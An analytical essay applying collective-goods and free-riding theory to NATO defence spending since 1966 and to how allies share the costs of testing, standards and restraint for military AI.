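To add joint products to the example, suppose the small ally gets a private marginal benefit of 1/q from its own spending q, perhaps because its troops also guard a disputed border. The large ally still stops buying when the total reaches 8, where another unit is worth 0.25 to the small ally through the alliance. The small ally keeps buying until its private marginal benefit falls to 0.75, so that the two benefits together equal the unit cost of 1, which happens when q is 1.33. The large ally buys the remaining 6.67, and the small ally's share of the cost rises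 from 0 to 17%.

The total has not changed, because the large ally cuts one unit for every unit the small ally adds. A small ally that spends more may only be saving the large one money. In this example, the total rises only if the large ally also gets a private benefit. If it too gets 1/q from its own spending, the total rises to about 9.2.

| Situation | Large ally buys | Small ally buys | Total | Small ally's share of cost |
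|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country alone | 8 | 2 | – | – |
| Allied, collective benefits only | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0% |
| Allied, small ally also has national benefits | 6.67 | 1.33 | 8 | 17% |
| Allied, both also have national benefits | 7.88 | 1.28 | 9.16 | 14% |

Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that national benefits make an alliance's shortfall less severe. They inferred that allies who quarrel a little, or suspect each other, may field larger forces than allies in perfect harmony, and they warned the United States not to hope for too much unity. They were right about larger forces, but larger forces don't necessarily bring the allies closer to the ideal. In the last row of the table, the ideal total is also higher, at 12, because each unit does more good. The allies reach 76% of it, compared with 80% without national benefits. With these formulas, they exceed 80% only when the national benefits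 are more than five times as strong.

### Benefits that an ally can withhold

The economist Todd Sandler and his co-authors did most to develop the joint-product model. Sandler and Cauley (1975), in *On the Economic Theory of Alliances*, argued that some defence spending is an impure public good, because its benefits can be divided and its owner can withhold them. An army is the obvious example. Soldiers spread along a longer border protect each mile of it less well, an effect known as force thinning, and brigades that a government sends to one ally's frontier are unavailable to defend another's.

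Sandler and Murdoch therefore sort the products of defence into three groups. Deterrence goes to all allies. Protection in wartime goes to the allies that the available forces cover. Some benefits go only to the country that pays, such as those from Britain's garrison in the Falklands or its campaign against terrorism in Northern Ireland. Burden-sharing depends on the proportion of total benefits that a country can lose by not paying, either because it must produce them itself or because an ally can withhold them. If the proportion is high, a small country that wants protection has to pay for it, and the exploitation hypothesis is much weaker.

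The proportion can change even when the alliance's membership does not. Until 1967, NATO relied on the threat of a massive American nuclear response to almost any Soviet advance, so its main product was close to a pure collective good. The alliance then adopted "flexible response", a plan to match its response to the scale of an attack and escalate only if necessary. This required conventional and nuclear forces to work together, and an ally that neglected its army might now attract an attack. The theory predicts that smaller allies had less reason to free-ride after 1967, which can be tested against NATO's spending record.

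A club good is one that a group can withhold from non-payers, such as a swimming pool for subscribers. *In Defense of a Collective Goods Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, Cauley and Forbes, 1980) defended club theory as a suitable tool for analysing alliances. In the Canadian Military Journal, Eli Berman and Ugurhan Berkok apply it to NATO, which they compare to a gated community. A prospective member compares joining at a given contribution with its "outside option" of staying out, while existing members compare that contribution with the extra cost of defending the newcomer. For Sweden and Finland, neutrality may have felt safer before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but it did not afterwards. Because both countries were capable and well placed, the other allies also gained from admitting them.

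An alliance can exclude non-members, but free-riders are usually members. A low defence budget does not cancel the alliance's promise to defend a member. NATO's guarantee can therefore be a club good with respect to non-members and a collective good among members.

The supplier of a military command system such as Maven can stop one customer's updates without weakening anyone else's system, so an ally that wants the system has to pay for it, as Poland has agreed to do. The theory therefore predicts less free-riding on this kind of AI capability than on nuclear deterrence, although an ally without the software may still benefit when its neighbours fight better.

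### Why smaller allies can hold out

In the basic model, governments don't bargain, and each chooses its own spending taking the others' as given. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that bargaining usually favours the smaller country, even though a large ally might be expected to do better by making threats. They credit this reasoning to the political scientist Klaus Knorr.

A large ally that carries out a threat to withhold its forces loses more than the small ally does, because it values the same forces more highly. It also has less to gain. In the worked example, the large ally could extract a contribution of at most a unit or two, while the small ally, by holding out, keeps the benefit of 8 units at no cost. The small ally's government can also see that the large ally would buy those 8 units anyway.

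A threat to expel the small ally is weak for related reasons. An alliance treaty normally binds its members for as long as it lasts and specifies little about who pays. By signing one, a large power therefore gives up its strongest bargaining tool, the threat not to help, before the argument about money begins. That threat was doubtful even before the treaty, because if the excluded country fell to the common enemy, the enemy would be stronger and the large power worse off. An alliance usually loses when a member leaves, whereas a company can gain by driving a competitor out of business. It would be even more dangerous for a large power to cut its own forces to make its allies contribute more, because an enemy might attack before the allies responded.

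Location, as well as size, can give a country bargaining power. Sandler and Murdoch imagine three square countries in a row, each with four borders that cost 1 apiece to defend. An alliance lowers their total cost from 12 to 8, because they no longer need to defend the borders between them. The middle country can demand a large part of the saving of 4, since the other two share no border and would save nothing without it. Small countries with long exposed frontiers have little bargaining power, because they stretch the alliance's forces and bring little in return.

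The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* argues that Washington has at times used the fear of abandonment to make allies contribute more, even allies that host many American troops. In June 2025, NATO members agreed to spend 5% of national income on defence and related needs by 2035, after President Trump had made a target of that size a condition of continued American involvement. Russia's war was also pushing European budgets up, so the pledge does not show how much Trump's threat contributed.

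Olson and Zeckhauser's model can explain how a threat to leave an alliance could make an ally spend more on defence. A government spends less when it expects more defence from its allies, so a believable threat raises its spending by lowering that expectation. The government that wanted a tenth of its resources in defence spent 5.5 when it expected 5 from its allies, and it would spend 10 if it expected nothing. The disagreement is about when a government would believe that the United States would leave, given what the United States would lose by leaving.

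The National Interest essay adds that Washington has a reason not to push its largest allies too hard, since an ally that pays for its own defence may become too independent. The 1966 theory largely leaves out this motive, because in its basic model a large ally cares only about how much defence there is and what it costs. Olson and Zeckhauser mention only in a footnote that some allies might accept less say over alliance policy in return for paying less.

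## Does NATO's record on defence spending show free-riding?

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on NATO's figures for 1964. They ranked the 14 members that had armed forces by national income and by the share of that income spent on defence, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The result was 0.49, so richer allies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence, as the exploitation hypothesis predicts. But with only 14 countries, a correlation must reach about 0.46 to pass even a lenient test of statistical significance, so the evidence was fragile.

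### A correlation that faded

Todd Sandler and John Forbes repeated the test in 1980. They found a correlation of 0.32 for 1960 and only 0.10 for 1975, and the link lost statistical significance after 1967. They attributed the change to flexible response, the doctrine NATO adopted that year, which gave smaller allies more reason to keep up their own armies. Bruce Russett, a political scientist, had already noticed the link weakening in 1970. Plümper and Neumayer (2015) review these early tests in *Free-riding in alliances* before offering their own.

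Oneal (1990), in *The theory of collective action and burden sharing in NATO*, agreed that the link had faded but explained it differently. His data reached back to 1950, and he added 10% to the spending of countries with conscript armies, because a draft pays soldiers less than their work is worth. Greece, Turkey and Portugal, three of the poorer allies, had come to spend heavily for national reasons, above all the rivalry between Greece and Turkey. This raised the burdens at the bottom of the income ranking. The other European allies were also cooperating more, which Oneal attributed to Europe's growing interdependence in general. Since this cooperation had not given Europeans a credible defence of their own, he concluded that NATO still produced something close to a pure collective good, whereas Sandler and Forbes took the same fading correlation as evidence that the good had changed.

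Regression analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, showed a weaker contrast between the periods before and after 1968. Oneal and Paul Diehl (1994) studied 1950 to 1986 and controlled for Soviet spending, superpower tension and each ally's recent military disputes. The estimated effect of an ally's size on its defence burden fell from 0.21 before 1968 to 0.05 afterwards, but it remained statistically significant. They also found that smaller members responded less than larger ones to Soviet spending. Sandler kept to the doctrinal explanation in later work with James Murdoch and Keith Hartley. Sandler and Murdoch (2000) found no evidence that small allies were free-riding on large ones in the 1990s, though their model predicted that this free-riding would return.

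By Olson and Zeckhauser's measure, free-riding has not returned in the most recent data. Applying their method to the tables in NATO (2025) gives a rank correlation of about 0.29 for the 27 allies with armed forces in 2014 and about 0.07 for the 31 in 2024.

### Why size and spending go together anyway

Plümper and Neumayer think that none of these correlations could have settled whether allies free-ride. They compare the United States with Denmark. Denmark has no strategic interests beyond the North Atlantic and north-western Europe, while the United States has troops in 150 countries and about 80% of the world's aircraft carriers. The United States would therefore spend a larger share of its income on defence even if NATO did not exist. From 1956 to 1988 it spent almost 7.5%, against an average of 2.1% for the other members, and nobody can tell from those two numbers how much of the difference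 is free-riding. Economists call it an identification problem when two causes produce the same pattern in the data. The problem also undermines the sceptics, because a fading correlation does not disprove free-riding.

Their solution is to ignore how much each ally spends and look at how its spending changes. A country's global interests affect the size of its budget a great deal, but they should have much less effect on whether the budget grows by 2% or 4% in a given year. For each ally, Plümper and Neumayer estimate

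growth in ally's spending = a × (US growth) + b × (Soviet growth, in years when it exceeds US growth) + other factors

The other factors include economic growth, involvement in wars and the ally's initial defence burden. An ally that fully matches American increases has an a of 1. An ally that doesn't respond to American increases but fully matches the Soviet Union whenever Moscow pulls ahead has a b of 1, and it also does its part to keep the balance steady. Plümper and Neumayer therefore call an ally a free-rider if a + b is less than 1. For example, if both superpowers raise spending by 3%, an ally free-rides when it raises its own by less, other things being equal.

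They applied this to 12 smaller allies from 1956 to 1988, leaving out Iceland, Luxembourg and Spain. Eleven fell short of 1. West Germany's total was 0.63, Norway's 0.51, Denmark's 0.37 and Britain's −0.36. The exception was Portugal, at 1.12. A dictatorship ruled Portugal for most of the period, and in its democratic years it too counts as a free-rider. In France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Turkey, spending grew more slowly when American spending grew faster, which is the direction that the reaction curve in Olson and Zeckhauser's basic model predicts.

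The data did not support the second half of the theory. The correlation between an ally's economic size and its degree of free-riding was 0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Geography mattered more than size. Once Plümper and Neumayer excluded Portugal, allies free-rode less if they bordered a Warsaw Pact country or lay within 150 miles of one by sea, and more the further their capitals were from Moscow. Their main result, that all the smaller allies except Portugal free-rode, held when they left out the Vietnam War years, used the spending of the whole Warsaw Pact or gave each country its own trend, although West Germany's status became uncertain.

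Britain's score shows the weakness of this method. Britain contributed more to NATO's total spending than any other smaller ally, 7.4% at its peak, but ranks as the worst free-rider of the 12. A test based on growth penalises a country that starts with a large budget and trims it, and favours one that starts low and catches up. Plümper and Neumayer admit that this could distort the ranking. They also say that their threshold of 1 is a matter of definition. Their evidence is strong that smaller allies did not keep pace with the superpowers, but weaker on why, because nobody can observe what a country such as Denmark would have spent without an alliance.

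### Other alliances and other models

NATO is one alliance with one dominant member, so its history may not be typical. Joshua Alley's *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (2021) covered 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. According to Poli Sci Data's summary, *Free-Riding in Alliances?*, Alley compared changes in military spending among members with different shares of the alliance's combined GDP and found little sign of free-riding by those with small shares. This agrees with Plümper and Neumayer on the effect of size. It is weaker evidence on their other finding, because comparing small members with large ones could miss free-riding that is equally common among both.

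Recent studies use spatial models, which treat each ally's budget as depending directly on the others' budgets. *Free Riding Reconsidered* (2023) reports that such studies found a significant negative link within NATO, meaning that governments spent less when their allies spent more. But it objects that the models were static and took too little account of how much a budget depends on the previous year's.

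The objection matters because defence budgets change slowly. A government cannot quickly dismiss a tenth of its army when an ally spends more, but it can let recruitment slip for ten years. Suppose that an ally cuts its budget by $0.10 in the first year for every extra $1 its partners spend, and that 80% of any change carries over into the next year. The cuts accumulate to $0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or $0.50, five times the first year's effect. A static model gives a single estimate for both the short-run and long-run effects. *Free Riding Reconsidered* finds that the long-run effect is larger.

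This helps to explain why the studies disagree. Plümper and Neumayer measured yearly growth in spending and found almost no carry-over, while spatial studies often measure spending levels, where carry-over is large. The studies also differ over whose spending an ally reacts to. Plümper and Neumayer considered only the two superpowers, because they judged that no single smaller ally was big enough to matter. A common threat complicates all these studies. If Russia frightens all members at once, their budgets rise together, and a model that does not fully account for that fear will make it look as if allies are encouraging one another to spend, which could hide free-riding.

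### The rise since 2014

In 2006, NATO defence ministers set a guideline of spending 2% of GDP on defence, and leaders renewed it at a summit in Wales in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Only 3 of the 27 allies with armed forces met it that year, and 7 of 29 in 2022, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). European allies and Canada increased their spending by 33% in real terms between 2014 and 2022, and by another 54% in the next three years, after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine.

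At The Hague in June 2025, the allies replaced the 2% guideline with the 5% pledge. By 2035, they are to spend at least 3.5% on core defence and up to 1.5% on related investment such as protecting infrastructure and networks, with a review in 2029. Spain obtained an exemption. Its prime minister capped the budget at about 2.1%, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. When leaders met again in Ankara in July 2026, NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) projected that five allies would meet the 3.5% guideline that year.

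The table shows core defence spending as a percentage of GDP. The first two columns of figures come from NATO's 2025 tables, where the 2024 figures are estimates. The 2026 projections come from a Reuters report, *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (Bayer, 2026), and *Defence Spending* (2026), a survey of NATO's July figures by the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS).

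| Country | 2014 | 2024 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 0.88 | 3.09 | 5.33 |
| Estonia | 1.90 | 3.37 | 5.11 |
| Latvia | 0.97 | 3.36 | 4.92 |
| Poland | 1.86 | 3.79 | 4.68 |
| Greece | 2.24 | 2.74 | 3.65 |
| United States | 3.71 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Germany | 1.16 | 2.00 | 2.69 |
| Britain | 2.14 | 2.33 | 2.56 |
| France | 1.82 | 2.03 | 2.22 |
| Italy | 1.13 | 1.50 | 2.1 |
| Belgium | 0.97 | 1.29 | 2.0 |
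| Slovenia | 0.98 | 1.37 | 1.61 |
| Europe and Canada together | 1.40 | 1.99 | 2.53 |

Five smaller allies now spend a larger share of their income on defence than the United States does, and three of them are among NATO's smallest economies. The Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker* (2025, updated April 2026) shows that Norway has become the first European ally to spend more per head than the United States. The United States still spends far more in dollars, about $850 billion against $634 billion for all other allies combined, but the others' share of the total has risen from 30.3% in 2021 to a projected 42.7%.

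Some of the reported figures were too high. NATO's *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2025* (2026) stated that every ally had reported spending at least 2% of GDP on defence in 2025. By July, NATO had actual budgets, which put Czechia at 1.86%, Slovenia at 1.57% and Albania at 1.48%.

### Threat, pressure or doubt?

NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) presents the higher spending as a response to Russia and terrorism. Every member, including the United States, had to consent to the text, so it would hardly have attributed the rise to American threats. The timing and geography of the rise are better evidence of its cause.

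The timing and distribution of allied defence spending suggest that Russia is the main reason for the increase. In the NATO tables, spending by European allies and Canada never grew by more than 6% a year between 2015 and 2022, a period that includes all of President Trump's first term and his complaints about allied budgets. It grew by 9% in 2023 and 19% in 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before Trump returned to office. The biggest spenders relative to GDP are the Baltic states and Poland, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus. Greece is an exception, but it already spent heavily in 2014, and its rivalry with Turkey has long given it its own reason to arm.

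American pressure explains the 2025 spending increases by allies far from Russia better than the Russian threat does. Belgium went from 1.29% of GDP to an estimated 2.00% in one year, Spain from 1.43% to 2.00% and Canada from 1.47% to 2.01%. Russia did not become much more dangerous to Spain in that time. The German broadcaster DW counted ten countries that reported between 2.00% and 2.05%. Separate assessments of the Russian threat would be unlikely to produce such similar figures, so these governments seem to have been meeting a target. The three countries that later turned out to be below 2% were all among the ten.

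The pressure continued in March 2026, when Trump complained that NATO countries had done "absolutely nothing" to help with Iran (Al-Monitor, 2026). In June his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe and said that America's "annual NATO dues" would depend on other countries meeting their targets. CSIS thinks he may have meant NATO's common funds, to which the United States contributes about 14.9% under a formula based on national income. These funds came to roughly $5.2 billion in 2025. The American share was under $0.8 billion, less than a thousandth of the US defence budget, so the review of forces is the more serious threat.

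Doubt about American protection is harder to separate from American pressure, because a threat to leave puts pressure on allies by making them doubt that protection. *Separable, not Separate*, a 2026 article by Vimont, Hans-Dieter Lucas and Adam Thomson, argues that Europe's trust in the United States "has been shattered" and that the Ankara summit did nothing to ease governments' private worries. It predicts that the American turn away from alliances will outlast Trump. Some recent decisions suggest that governments are preparing for this. Britain and France agreed in July 2025 to cooperate on nuclear weapons, and President Macron offered other allies a dialogue on nuclear deterrence in March 2026. These steps point to doubt as well as pressure, because a government that only wanted to satisfy Washington could have bought more American aircraft.

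In the collective-goods model, an ally spends more when it faces a greater threat or doubts that others will protect it, so the rise in spending since 2022 does not refute the theory. The rise may even mean that free-riding is ending, if allies are replacing protection they no longer expect. But the theory's best-known prediction, that the smallest allies spend the smallest share of their income on defence, does not hold in NATO today.

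### What carries over to AI

The spending record gives some guidance on what to expect from smaller allies on safety rules for military AI. An ally's size does not predict its effort well, so there is no reason to assume that Estonia will do less than France. What an ally stands to lose and its confidence in the leading ally matter more.

A threat that reduces free-riding on defence spending could increase it on safety. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made governments spend more on defence, but a government that expects an attack may also want to field new weapons quickly, and testing them takes time.

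The same identification problem applies to military AI. The United States has many more military AI systems than Estonia, so it would have more to test even without allies. If Estonia's defence ministry has written fewer test procedures, that may be because it has fewer systems that need them.

The comparison is unreliable because defence spending is hard to measure. NATO has used a common definition of defence expenditure since 1963. NATO (2026) sets it out in detail, for example by including soldiers' pensions but not civil defence. Even with this definition, it took months to discover that three allies had missed the 2% target. The newer 1.5% category is vaguer. NATO predicts that 17 allies will reach 1.5% this year, but ICDS notes that the official figures do not track progress towards it.

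No comparable account exists of what allies spend on making military AI safe. Research and development counts as defence expenditure, so a ministry that spends €10 million on testing a target-recognition program could report it the same way as €10 million spent on making the program faster. The pay of lawyers who review weapons is included in personnel spending. Restraint is even harder to measure, because a government that decides not to buy an autonomous weapon has no spending to report. If it spends the savings on schools, it will appear to contribute less in NATO's tables.

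Without a number, allies also lack a target that others can hold them to. Belgium's rise from 1.29% to 2.00% of GDP was possible because everyone could see the shortfall. NATO's promise that AI will be "appropriately understandable and transparent" gives critics no figure to quote, though it also gives governments no figure they could meet while neglecting the substance.

Plümper and Neumayer's method could still be useful because it depends on changes rather than totals. Researchers can date changes in American policy and check what other allies did next. If smaller allies have been relying on American safety rules to avoid writing their own, they should write more when Washington loosens its rules, just as a government spends more on defence when it expects less from its allies. If they loosen theirs as well, dependence on American systems or agreement with the new policy is a more likely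 explanation than free-riding. This reasoning assumes that safety rules benefit the whole alliance, as deterrence does.

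## Are safety rules a collective good?

An ally can free-ride on another's safety rules only if it can benefit from them without contributing. Safety work on military AI has three main benefits. Testing reveals how systems fail. Standards shared between allies let one country's engineers use another's data and test results. Ruling out certain uses of AI may spare civilians and make accidental escalation less likely.

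In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI safety is a global collective good. They distinguish safe AI, which benefits everyone, from the tools that help achieve it, which a government may keep to itself to preserve a technological lead. The same distinction applies within an alliance, where some products of safety work are much easier for an ally to withhold than others.

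| Product | Who benefits | Can an ally withhold it? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from testing | Allies that use the same or similar systems | Yes, by keeping the results secret | The ally that runs the tests |
| Shared standards | Allies that adopt them, and more so as others join | Yes, but a standard with fewer users is worth less | Mainly allies that must change their systems to comply |
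| Restraint | Allies that would share the blame or the danger, and people outside the alliance | Hardly | Each ally that gives up a use |

### Sum, best effort and weakest effort

In Olson and Zeckhauser's basic model, allies' contributions add up. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compares this sum with two other rules: best-shot, under which only the largest contribution counts, and weakest-link, under which only the smallest does. The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with a city's defences. The builders' efforts add up if a wall's strength depends on the total work put into it. The weakest effort decides if attackers can climb over the wall's lowest point, and the best effort decides if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

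Suppose three allies measure their safety effort on one scale, where a higher number means more caution. Acting alone, the leader would choose 2, and the two more cautious allies would choose 6 and 8. As in the earlier example, each unit costs 1, and an ally values another unit less as the alliance becomes safer. If Q is the alliance's level of safety, the leader values another unit at 2/Q and the others value it at 6/Q and 8/Q.

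If the total, Q, is the sum of the allies' efforts, it starts at 16. At that level even the most cautious ally, the one at 8, values the last unit at 0.5, so all three cut back. The most cautious ally stops cutting when the total reaches 8, and the other two contribute nothing.

If only the best effort counts, Q starts at 8, and the other two allies can stop working without reducing safety. Varian expects the ally that values safety most relative to its cost to do all the work, but this is not certain. If the ally at 6 has already done its work, the ally at 8 would have to spend 8 to raise the level from 6 to 8, a gain worth about 2.3 to it, so it would do better to accept 6.

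If only the weakest effort counts, Q starts at 2, and 10 of the 16 units achieve nothing. The cautious allies cut back to 2 but no further, because any further cut would make the alliance less safe.

| Rule | Safety if the allies keep to 2, 6 and 8 | What the cautious allies do | Safety that results | Best level for the three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | One supplies 8 and the other stops | 8 | 16 |
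| Best shot | 8 | One supplies everything and the other stops | 8, or possibly 6 | 16 |
| Weakest link | 2 | Both drop to 2 | 2 at most | 5.3 each |

Under the sum and best-shot rules, a cautious ally free-rides, stopping because someone else is doing the work, but under the weakest-link rule it cuts back because its extra work benefits nobody. Hirshleifer therefore expected underprovision to be lowest under the weakest-link rule, higher under the sum rule and highest under the best-shot rule. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed that people free-ride least when the weakest effort counts and most when the best one does.

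The example seems to contradict this, since the weakest-link allies reach only 38% of their ideal level, compared with 50% under the sum. They fall this far short because they differ so much. Three allies that each wanted a level of 8 would reach 8 under the weakest-link rule, which is also their ideal. Varian shows that this holds for any number of identical members. A gap between allies is therefore especially harmful when the product depends on the weakest effort. Adding allies does not help, because a new member can lower the minimum but cannot raise it.

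Theory alone cannot show which rule fits a real alliance. *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances* (Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler, 1994) introduces a statistical test that distinguishes best-shot from weakest-link alliances and applies it to four, including the Warsaw Pact. Governments do not report their safety work in figures that would allow a similar test, so the three products of that work have to be examined separately.

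### Knowledge from testing

Knowledge from testing is close to a best-shot good, in that one thorough test helps the alliance more than 32 superficial ones. Once an American team has discovered that a program mistakes snow-covered tractors for tanks, a Danish team learns little more by repeating the test on the same program.

The United States, as the leader, is the most likely supplier. Its score of 2 in the example measures how cautious it is. If the scale measured testing capacity, the order would probably reverse, because the United States has the most systems to test and the most data about them. It would also test for its own benefit, since its soldiers have to work beside these weapons. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and interest to supply a public good whatever others do. They add that such states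 may set standards that mainly serve themselves.

European governments have behaved roughly as the theory predicts. According to ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), they assumed that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would continue to comply with the principles the allies had agreed. A government that assumes this has less reason to test the weapons itself. But the assumption could also reflect ordinary trust in a long-standing supplier, or an inability to test software whose inner workings the manufacturer keeps secret.

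The best-shot rule is only an approximation. Tests on a desert range show little about how a system will behave in an Estonian forest in winter, so Estonia would add something by testing there. Economists including Cornes (2007) call these milder cases "better shot".

Unlike deterrence, test results are a club good, because their owner can share them with a few allies and keep them secret from others. The AUKUS partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States works this way. In a 2023 trial, teams from the three countries jointly developed, tested and shared machine-learning models for identifying targets, according to Breaking Defense. They then retrained the models to recognise new targets. The UK government says the wider aim is to speed up the three countries' "collective understanding" of AI and autonomy. Germany and Japan are not members, so they have no automatic right to what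 the teams learned.

Sharing is harder inside a larger group, as NATO's workarounds for commercial data show. The declaration that 35 states signed at the REAIM summit in Spain in February 2026 encourages them to share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

Lack of access to the systems can be a further obstacle. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began helping defenders repair the flaws. By July, Washington was deciding which NATO allies could use such models, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). An ally without access still benefits when a supplier repairs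 software the ally uses, but it cannot test the model or use it to look for flaws in software that only its own forces use.

A government may also keep a finding secret because publishing it would help a rival. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, but a competitor may infer from it that the laboratory is probably ahead and speed up. Suppose a laboratory values the benefits of a warning at 5 and expects an even chance that its rival will speed up. A less advanced laboratory that would lose 2 if the rival sped up publishes whenever preparing the report costs less than 4. An advanced laboratory that would lose 8 publishes only when the report costs less than 1. The laboratories with the most knowledge to share are therefore the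 most likely to withhold it.

Ding's model is about competing companies, but the Pentagon faces a similar choice when a test report would reveal to China what an American system can do. Ding also finds that a confidential channel makes a rival less likely to speed up after each public warning, which supports sharing findings within a small group such as AUKUS, though small groups leave out most allies.

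Some safety work is easier to share because it reveals little about capability. Blomquist and colleagues put testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms in this category. Reliability improvements are harder to share because software that makes fewer mistakes is also a better weapon. Smaller allies can therefore expect to free-ride on American testing methods more easily than on test results for the most advanced systems.

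### Shared standards

The collective-goods theory fits shared standards less well, because the main difficulty with them is coordination. Drivers, for example, all need to keep to the same side of the road, and once they do, nobody gains by switching.

Suppose the leader and a smaller ally each have a format for labelling target data. Sharing a format is worth 5 to each of them, and each gains 1 more from using its own. If both use the leader's format, the leader gets 6 and the smaller ally 5. If the smaller ally insists on its own, their systems cannot exchange data and each gets only 1. The smaller ally therefore has no reason to leave the common format, even though it would have preferred its own. Allies may argue about whose format to adopt and who should pay for converting, but a free-rider would gain nothing by staying out.

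This objection to the collective-goods approach is right about formats but applies less to demanding standards. Complying with a standard that requires a thousand hours of testing is expensive, and an ally could save money by signing it and testing for only a hundred. If its partners accept its certificates without checking, they may receive a system that nobody has tested properly. The weakest-link rule then applies, because a common certificate is only as reliable as the least careful ministry that issues it. Blomquist and colleagues put the joint development of safety assessment standards under the sum rule. That seems to describe drafting well, since each country's experts can improve the text, but not compliance.

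Allies can also adopt the same technical standards without agreeing on what a machine may do. STANAG 4586, for example, lets one country's ground station give tasks to another's drone. Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* points out that such arrangements do not determine whose national limit applies when a shared machine is about to act.

### Restraint in a shared network

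When allies fight separately, each government's rules govern its own weapons, and one ally's caution can reduce the total harm even if another is careless. A shared targeting network connects sensors and weapons from several countries. If one country's radar finds a target and another country's drone may strike it without human approval, the first country's requirement for human approval of its own strikes does not protect that target. Restraint in such a network is close to a weakest-link good, so rules stricter than the loosest member's add little protection.

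Extra effort by the more cautious allies may still add some safety, because a network will not always pass a target to its least restrained weapon. In a correction to the earlier paper, Hirshleifer (1985) described intermediate cases in which each contribution has a weight and the smallest contribution gets the largest weight. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, efforts of 2, 6 and 8 produce 2 + 3 + 2, or 7, units of safety. The two more cautious allies supply 14 of the 16 units of effort but account for only 5 of the 7 units of safety. They have a reason to keep their efforts above 2, though a weaker one than if those efforts counted in full.

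Under the strict weakest-link rule, a written standard could raise the three allies' level of care to 2, but not to their ideal level of 5.3. Any common level from 0 to 2 is stable, because no ally gains by being more careful than the others. Allies that expect carelessness from each other could therefore all end up at 0, although each would prefer 2. Varian suggests that a standard of due care can give everyone the same level to aim at. To get the allies to 5.3, Varian's model relies on a court that makes a careless party pay for the damage to others, and NATO has no such court.

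The ally with the loosest safety rules is not necessarily the alliance's leader. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026) notes that the AUKUS navies have already practised controlling one another's autonomous craft. It warns that a smaller ally's machine could open fire and commit the United States to an escalation it did not choose. The United States therefore has its own reasons to want restraint from its allies.

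### Why smaller allies may offer more restraint

Restraint could reverse the exploitation hypothesis and leave smaller allies doing more than their share. Testing costs a ministry money, but restraint requires it to give up things its forces could otherwise do. The more military AI a state has, the more it gives up when it accepts a limit. The reversal is an inference from the theory, and nobody has tested it on allies' weapons rules.

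In the example, each ally chooses for itself a level of restraint equal to its benefit divided by its cost. The numbers 2, 6 and 8 could therefore arise as follows.

| Ally | Benefit from restraint | Cost of each unit | Level it would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Middle ally | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Small ally | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The leader here values restraint five times as much as the small ally does, but chooses only a quarter as much of it because it gives up twenty times as much for each unit. In general, the leader offers less restraint than the ally when its lead in capability is larger than its lead in what it stands to gain from restraint. That may well be true of the United States and Britain, since the American lead in servers and notable AI models is larger than its lead in economic size, though servers and models are crude measures of military capability.

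The leader's low number, then, does not prove that it cares little about safety. The ideal common level for the alliance under the weakest-link rule is 5.3 when every unit costs each ally the same, but 60/23, or about 2.6, with the costs in the table. That is only slightly above what the leader would choose on its own. The smaller allies' complaint that the alliance is too careless is much stronger if the leader undervalues restraint than if restraint is simply expensive for it. However, the model counts only benefits to the allies and gives no weight to civilians in the country where they are fighting, who could gain most from restraint.

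There are good reasons to doubt the reversal. A small ally's strict rules may achieve little because they bind few weapons, whereas a limit that burdens the leader twenty times as heavily probably prevents more harm. A small state may also need autonomous weapons more than one would guess from its present arsenal. Estonia has few soldiers and a long border with Russia, so a promise never to use such weapons could greatly weaken its defence in the future.

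Research on technology races gives mixed support to the idea that weaker states are more cautious. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a mathematical model of states competing over risky technology, implies that a far less capable state will not use the technology unless it catches up. Both papers concern rivals rather than allies. They suggest that a small ally's restraint may last only as long as it has little prospect of building the weapon.

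A small ally might exchange this restraint for knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the weaker competitor gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. An alliance could make a similar bargain over testing knowledge, which the leader has and can withhold. But the smaller ally's promise would be worth little if that ally could not have built the technology anyway.

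### National law

Governments also have their own reasons to be cautious. A writer on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, stresses that Australian soldiers will fight beside allies but "answer to Australian law and to the Australian people". An Australian officer who approves an unlawful strike cannot use a partner's looser rules as a defence.

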